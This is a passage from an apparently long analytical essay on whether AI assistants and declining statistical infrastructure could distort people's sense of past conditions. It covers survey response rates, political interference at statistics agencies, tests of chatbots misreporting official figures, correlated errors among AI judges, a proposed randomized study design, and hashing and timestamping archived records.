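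Statistical offices try to prevent this bias by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Studies that GAO reviewed found that the remaining bias in the US unemployment rate was small, but none of them looked at data after 2021. The BLS also cautions that response rates are a poor guide to bias. A December 2018 copy of its *Household and establishment survey response rates*, stored in a government web archive, contains the same caution, and far more people answered then, so the caution doesn't seem to be an excuse for today's lower rates.

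The loss of precision is better established. The BLS used to require unemployment estimates precise enough for a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points to be statistically significant. In April 2025 it relaxed this to 0.3 points. That hurts traders and central bankers, who care about small monthly movements, more than a historian comparing 2026 with 1996, who can average twelve months to reduce random error.

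The most detailed records may disappear first, because a national total can be published at much lower response rates than figures for one small industry. The BLS, for example, no longer publishes employment figures for breakfast cereal manufacturing. Too few employers remain in the sample, partly because manufacturing has shrunk.

Britain's problems are more serious. Response to the survey fell so low in 2023 that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) temporarily suspended the official releases, as the IMF's chief statistician recalls in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025). Responses rose from about 44,000 at the low point to 77,927 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 84,000 in late 2019, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026). But the ONS had also set out to enlarge the sample, so the recovery doesn't show that people are as willing to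 answer as before.

In November 2026 the ONS reported that unemployment had fallen by 0.3 percentage points in a quarter, to 4.6%. It said the fall was partly due to a change in who was surveyed, because the group leaving the sample had higher unemployment than the group joining it. FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026) reports that tax records showed 32,000 fewer employees on payrolls over the same quarter. Payroll data leave out the self-employed, so the two sources needn't match, but readers who saw both had reason to doubt that the job market was improving.

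The ONS no longer plans to seek reaccreditation for the old survey, according to ABC Money's *13.9% of UK households have nobody in work, ONS figures show* (2026). It is focusing on an online-first replacement and plans to switch to it in 2027. In 2024 it told users that it wanted more time to run both surveys in parallel. An overlap would help connect the two series, but the new survey would still be linked to an old one in poor condition.

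### Can a president change the numbers?

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Hours earlier, her agency had reported just over 70,000 new jobs for July and cut its figures for May and June by 258,000. Trump claimed she had "faked the Jobs Numbers", but there was no evidence of this, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. The revision was unusually large, but the BLS had been revising its monthly figures this way since 1982.

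Trump first chose E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to replace her, but the White House withdrew him after critics questioned his qualifications. A year after the dismissal, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the BLS in 2015. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that the vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so the narrow margin isn't strong evidence of how senators viewed him.

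Dismissing a commissioner gives the next one a reason to fear publishing bad news, even if it changes no figures. There is some evidence that the BLS kept working normally. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of employment in March 2025 by 0.5%, but this was a weak test of its independence because most of the year covered by the revision fell under Joe Biden. All 14 specialists GAO interviewed said BLS methods followed accepted practice, but GAO began its work before the dismissal, and the group was too small to represent users in general.

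Faking US job figures for long would be difficult because state agencies hold the unemployment insurance records, and a national total that diverged from them would attract attention. In Argentina, official figures lost their independence, and by 2007 private analysts put inflation at up to three times the official rate, according to Kroese. Although the analysts noticed the gap, anyone who now wants a baseline for Argentine prices in those years can't simply use the official series.

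Neglect can do similar damage with less publicity. When Nigeria updated the basis of its GDP figures after 20 years, its economy turned out to be almost 60% bigger than estimated. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget has fallen 22% since 2010, adjusted for inflation, by one estimate that Kroese cites. In 2025 the government also abolished three committees that had advised it on the jobs data and other statistics.

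Governments can also take down what they have published. In early 2025, US agencies removed thousands of web pages and some datasets, many of them to comply with Trump's orders on gender and diversity. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, took down data from its long-running survey of high-school students. A federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors relied on, and much of the material returned.

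Others had already made copies. The End of Term Archive, a project of several libraries and archives, has copied federal websites around the end of each presidential term since 2008. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab copied the datasets listed on data.gov, the government's data catalogue, and volunteers in the Data Rescue Project collected more. These efforts can preserve only data that has already been collected. If an agency stops asking students about their health, there will be no new results to compare with the old ones.

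AI caused neither the falling response rates nor the political interference. Both would threaten baselines if nobody had ever built a chatbot.

### AI inside the statistical office

Statistical offices have started to use language models, mostly for routine work with text. The ONS (2026) told a member of the public that it uses or is testing tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that staff remain accountable for what they produce. According to IGC's *Artificial intelligence in national statistics*, Zambia's statistical agency is testing language models that classify the occupations of people in its labour force survey, with promising results so far.

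The Australian Bureau of Statistics used ChatGPT to draft descriptions for its official list of occupations. Information Age's *ABS used ChatGPT to write ANZSCO job descriptions* reports that the drafts scored around 69% on both precision and recall after several rounds of changes to a 480-word prompt. Precision is roughly how much of the output is correct, and recall is how much of the correct content it includes. The drafts therefore needed checking, but two thirds of the bureau's analysts couldn't tell a sample of them from human writing, so checkers can't count on errors to be obvious.

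A mistake in a description can do more damage than a mistake in coding one person's job, because the description helps define the category. The main risk in coding is that a change of model creates a false trend, as in the example of the hostile posts.

The office can catch this with the same kind of overlap it would use for a new survey, if it keeps people's original descriptions of their jobs. Both precautions are old, and an office that already takes them can adopt a language model with fairly little risk to its statistical series.

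### How accurately do assistants report official figures?

Most people don't read statistical releases, so they get the numbers secondhand. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested how accurately ChatGPT relays such numbers by asking it for growth rates in the G7, a group of seven large economies, from 2018 to 2025. ChatGPT had to take them from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular report on the world economy.

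Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) summarises the results:

| How the IMF asked | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

Five attempts can't produce 14%, so the percentages must refer to parts of answers, probably the individual figures, of which a complete table has 56. Surprisingly, ChatGPT did worst when it had the report, which should have made the task easier. The account omits the model version, and Kroese had already described similar failures in December 2025, so the test may not reflect current assistants.

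Kroese writes that most of the wrong numbers were close to the right ones. He considers small errors arguably more dangerous than large ones because people are less likely to notice them. For a long-run baseline, though, small errors matter mainly if they are mostly in the same direction. If growth rates are half a percentage point too high every year, an economy looks about 4% bigger than it is after eight years. The published accuracy figures don't show whether the errors were mostly in one direction.

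In June 2025, two data scientists tested several AI tools for the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025). They asked the tools how much UK GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
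| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

ChatGPT and Copilot got some numbers wrong but still showed the economy shrinking in the second half of the year. Perplexity and Google's search summary showed it growing in every quarter, with Google's summary putting first-quarter growth at 9.6%. Scoring the answers only as right or wrong would hide this important difference. Perplexity also gave a different answer each time, while Copilot got everything right on its second attempt. Claude gave no figures but pointed to the right sources, which is arguably better for readers willing to open them.

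Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports that one of the two testers, Jaan Nellis, blamed most of the errors on searches that found old pages with outdated figures. The ONS had revised its figures for the first two quarters of 1973 at some point after 2018, and both versions were still online. ChatGPT's answer differed only in those two quarters, so it may have found an earlier official figure rather than invented one. Keeping old releases lets historians check what people knew at the time, but an assistant that ignores the release dates can present outdated figures as current.

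This was a single question asked in the summer of 2025, and Nellis found Google's tools more consistent by September. Assistants also seem to do better with recent, widely reported numbers than with figures like those for 1973, which few news sites were repeating that summer. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, models with web search estimated US inflation for March 2026 at about 2.6% before the official release and changed to the official 3.3% afterwards. They adjusted their unemployment and GDP estimates in the same way.

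The IMF's solution is a tool called StatGPT. Its language model turns the user's question into a query for an official database, which returns the published figure, so the model doesn't generate the number itself. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, say this retrieves the exact figure "every time", but they are describing their own organisation's product. An exact figure can also answer the wrong question. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a request for growth and inflation in the G7 leads to 20 possible sources and several measures of both growth and inflation. The tool also needs access to the right database, and in 2025 it was not yet connected to the main British ones.

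Most people can therefore hear a wrong version of a sound statistical series. Someone who read on Perplexity that Britain's economy grew throughout 1973 had a false baseline, even though the correct figures were on the ONS website the whole time. An assistant could also report the British unemployment rate for autumn 2026 perfectly and still pass on any error that the survey's rotation had introduced. Improving only the surveys or only the assistants would leave one of these problems in place.

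### What no statistical office counts

Official statistics leave out much of what people regard as normal, so an assistant has no official series to misreport in those areas. Statistical offices track jobs, prices and births, which they can define and measure the same way every month. They have no equivalent of the unemployment rate for how much privacy people expect from an employer or what they feel free to say in public.

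Academic surveys fill some of the gap. The General Social Survey, run from the University of Chicago, has asked Americans since 1972 whether they would let people with unpopular views give a speech in their community. The answers record what people say they would tolerate in others, which may differ from what they dare to say themselves.

Privacy norms would be hard to measure with official surveys, because the people who care most about privacy are probably the least likely to answer. The falling response rate may be a rough record of a changing norm, since it shows how many households will tell a government interviewer about their lives, but it also reflects missed calls and busy people. To find out what an office clerk in 1995 would have refused to tell a stranger, a historian has to rely on letters, novels, complaints and the memories of people from that time. If an AI account got this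 wrong, the error would be much harder to refute than a wrong GDP figure.

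## Can the claim be tested with tools that may themselves have drifted?

Testing whether AI has shifted a baseline requires records, human judgement or software, and according to the argument all of these may drift. Suppose a survey finds that people describe life in 1990 accurately. A believer can reply that the records used to check their answers are slanted too. If a language model finds no change in how hostile people are online, a believer can say that its standard for hostility may have shifted along with theirs. If historians see nothing wrong, a believer can point out that they use the same AI assistants as everyone else. Because a believer can attribute every sign of stability to a shifted baseline, no observation counts against the claim, and the claim gives nobody a reason to expect one result rather than another.

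*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar criticism of warnings that AI will destroy the world. It argues that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence a reader would expect from its title.

The objection succeeds against the strong conclusion that a slow change could become undetectable. A historian who uncovers a long decline proves only that this decline was detectable, and a believer can always say that others remain undiscovered. The conclusion could still be true, but it's hard to see what evidence would justify much confidence in it.

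Possible drift in the tools doesn't prevent researchers from testing the weak conclusion, that slow changes become harder to detect. They can measure that difficulty, for example by how wrong people are about the past or how long it takes to correct them. They can also start with records that no AI system has altered, such as a price list that a library has kept on paper since 1975.

### Predictions that could fail

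If AI accounts are slanted and people remember them, as the five premises require, at least four things should follow:

1. Heavy users of AI assistants misjudge past conditions more than light users of the same age, education and news habits.
2. Heavy users' errors lean in the same direction as the assistants' errors.
3. The gap between heavy and light users is larger for topics with few surviving records.
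4. Current models' answers differ from those of stored older models in a consistent direction, and are further from what dated documents show.

The last part of the fourth prediction matters because a newer model may just be more accurate. If its answers match the documents more closely, the difference is an improvement.

Ecologists have already run a test that could be adapted for the first three. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. Respondents ranked the birds they recognised by how common each was at the time of the survey and when the respondent was 18, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). All age groups had similar views of the present, but older people's accounts of the past fitted the biological data better, although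 they had to think back further. If younger people's accounts had fitted equally well, that would have counted against a shifted baseline. A new round could also ask people how often they use AI.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people absorb AI's errors, though it uses forecasts instead of memories. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Spiro then checked whether the human forecasts on Metaculus had moved towards the models' forecasts.

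Human forecasts had moved closer to the models' forecasts, but mainly because they were moving towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that people had moved about 2.3% of the way towards the models, with a margin of error from −2.7% to 7.3%. This is very weak evidence about ordinary users in 2026. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when nobody could have consulted GPT-4o because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

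Spiro's other findings complicate the second prediction. Before ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasting errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87), perhaps because the models had learned these errors from human writing. A heavy user who shares a model's mistake may therefore have made it before using the model. To attribute the mistake to the model, researchers would have to show that the resemblance grows as people use the model more. In Spiro's data the resemblance disappeared after the launch (−0.28), but with only five subject areas neither correlation is reliable.

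### One study in detail

Heavy users may differ from light users in ways that matching misses, so a stronger test would assign people to their sources at random. It could work as follows:

1. Historians choose 40 quantities, such as the price of bread in a certain town in 1975, and fix the answers from dated documents. Half of the documents are easy to find online and half exist only on paper.
2. They seal the questions and answers until the study ends.
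3. Researchers recruit 3,000 adults and randomly give each of them one kind of source: an AI assistant, scans of original documents, or whatever they would normally use except AI.
4. Each participant estimates ten of the quantities. Once a week for a month, they then read about the topics with their assigned source and write a short account.
5. They estimate the other 30 quantities straight afterwards, and again after one month and one year.
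6. Researchers save every AI answer along with its date and model version.

The group without AI is there because few people read original documents, so comparing assistants only with those would be unfair.

The score has to show the direction of an error as well as its size. If P is the past level in the documents, N the present level and E a participant's estimate, the score is

s = (E − P) / (N − P)

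A score of 0 means the participant's estimate was exactly right, and a score of 1 means they described the past as identical to the present. A negative score means they exaggerated the change. For example, the cod stock was 1.26 million tonnes in 1852 and 50,000 tonnes later. Someone who estimated the 1852 stock at 300,000 tonnes would score 0.79.

The test should use a mix of quantities, about half that have risen since the documents were written and half that have fallen. If all of them had fallen, someone who always guesses low would seem to have a shifted baseline. Quantities that have barely changed are unsuitable, because dividing by a tiny difference turns small mistakes into huge scores.

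If the AI group scores higher than the group using its usual sources, AI is pulling people's idea of the past towards the present. If it scores the same or lower, the weak conclusion's claim about memory fails for these topics. The saved answers would also show whether participants repeated the errors they had read.

Sealing the questions stops developers from training on them, but earlier exposure to the answers can still distort a comparison. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the gap between leading cloud models and smaller local ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on forecasting questions whose outcomes came after every model's training cutoff. Questions about 1975 can't be protected this way, so the nearest substitute is to draw them from documents that nobody has digitised.

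For the sample size, a reasonable target is d = 0.14, the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries on opinion. The standard formula for comparing two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This gives 800 people per group, or 2,400 in total. If a fifth drop out, the researchers need to recruit 3,000. Halving the effect to d = 0.07 quadruples the number to 3,200 per group. The estimates from before the reading help, however. If they have a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number needed by 36%, to about 510.

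Researchers can't make up for a small sample by counting every answer separately, because one person's 30 answers aren't independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same problem with ten AI judges comparing systems. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted each example once did not.

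A baseline study could copy some of its practical methods from *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether talking to AI reduces conspiracy beliefs. *Just the Facts* measured people's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation and used a language model to flag answers that seemed AI-written. It also reported how many people were excluded at each step, including 297 who failed or didn't reach an attention check and 38 who gave no final answer. The main practical risk in a baseline study is that people outside the chatbot group secretly use chatbots, which would make the groups look more alike than they should.

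### Why asking three assistants isn't three checks

Instead of running a study, a reader might ask several assistants the same question and trust the answer they agree on. This helps only if the assistants make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation even an unlimited number of assistants would never be worth more than 1.8.

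The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A pair with one of each is therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, more than the three leading models together. But a check needs to be reasonably accurate as well as independent. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and adding them to the leading ones didn't produce the most accurate majority vote.

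The task was judging responses rather than recalling history, but other tests had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The majority vote did worse even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

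Agreement between assistants still has some value as evidence. Among 198 science problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found only four genuine cases of the whole panel agreeing on a wrong answer. In each case, the models shared a convention or assumption, such as the usual way to report a quantity. A shifted baseline is also a shared assumption, so agreement between assistants is least reassuring when testing for one.

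Paper records, physical measurements and stored model versions together provide a better check than several current assistants because their errors have different causes. A captain in 1852 could miscount his fish, and a biologist could get a growth rate wrong, but neither mistake makes the other more likely, so it matters that the logbook estimate of the cod stock came close to the one from late twentieth-century data. A stored model is less independent because it shares much of its training text with its successors, but it can't have learned from anything written after its training ended.

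### Proving that a file hasn't changed

A record is a useful check only if nobody has altered it. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found evidence that archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages and has no connection with the Internet Archive, had edited some of its copies. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the site's operator was attacking a small blog at the time, and that the edited copies showed the blog owner's name in place of one of the operator's aliases. English Wikipedia linked to the site almost 700,000 times, and its editors decided to remove the links.

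A hash can reveal this kind of tampering. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If a library publishes a file's hash in 2026, a reader in 2040 can run the same program on the file and compare the two hashes. The library should store hashes and files separately, because someone who can alter both can hide the change. The historians in the study above could also publish a hash of their sealed answers, to prove later that they hadn't adjusted them to suit the results.

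A trusted timestamp is evidence that a piece of data existed before a particular time. *RFC 3161* (Adams et al., 2001) defines an internet standard under which an outside authority issues these timestamps. Other systems avoid relying on one authority by recording hashes in the Bitcoin ledger, which thousands of computers store and nobody can easily backdate.

In 2017 the OpenTimestamps project timestamped about 750 million files from the Internet Archive with a single Bitcoin transaction, as Peter Todd explains in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*. Its software combined the files' hashes in pairs, hashed each pair, and repeated this until one hash remained. Each round halves the number of hashes, so about 30 rounds are enough, and a reader needs only about 30 hashes to check any one file. A file with a 2017 timestamp already existed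 in 2017, so a 2026 language model can't have written it.

These methods have practical problems with web pages. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) downloaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 14 months. About 88% of the pages produced more than one hash, usually for innocent reasons such as a new banner or a replacement image from a slightly different date. Hashes work much better for files that stay the same, such as datasets and scans. The timestamps also need maintenance. On the social network Mastodon, verpcr complained that the page for looking up the 2017 timestamps had been down for over five years, and Todd replied that there had been no progress on working with the Internet Archive.

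Even a perfect timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. As Todd puts it, timestamps "by themselves" can't "prove a file is legit". If a captain lied in his logbook, a scan of the page would still have a valid hash. The scan's timestamp would also date from 2026, so it couldn't prove that anyone wrote the page in 1852.

Hashes also can't show that the surviving files are representative. If a website deleted half its articles about abortion, every remaining article would still pass the check. If someone had published hashes of the complete archive beforehand, a reader could see that files were missing but couldn't recover their contents. Hashes wouldn't reveal stories the website never covered.

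### Don't people still have to interpret the records?

A sceptic could accept all these precautions and still object that someone has to read the documents. If readers' idea of normal has shifted, they may misread a true record, and whoever checks their reading may have the same problem. Adding more records doesn't obviously help. The computer scientist Michael Nelson adapts an old saying about clocks to describe web archives that disagree: "the person with two archives is never sure".

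But the person with two archives at least knows that something is wrong, unlike the person with one. A third source with different faults can often show which of the two is mistaken. If three checks are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three share the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time. A shift would stay hidden only if every check went wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount.

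This reply works best for records that need little interpretation. A reader in 2040 may have strange ideas about the sea, but will probably still understand a record that a crew of eight landed more than 1,000 cod in a day. The reply is weaker for something like rudeness, because judging whether a letter from 1995 was rude requires knowing what counted as rude then. People who remember 1995 can still correct some misreadings, so it is best to ask them now.
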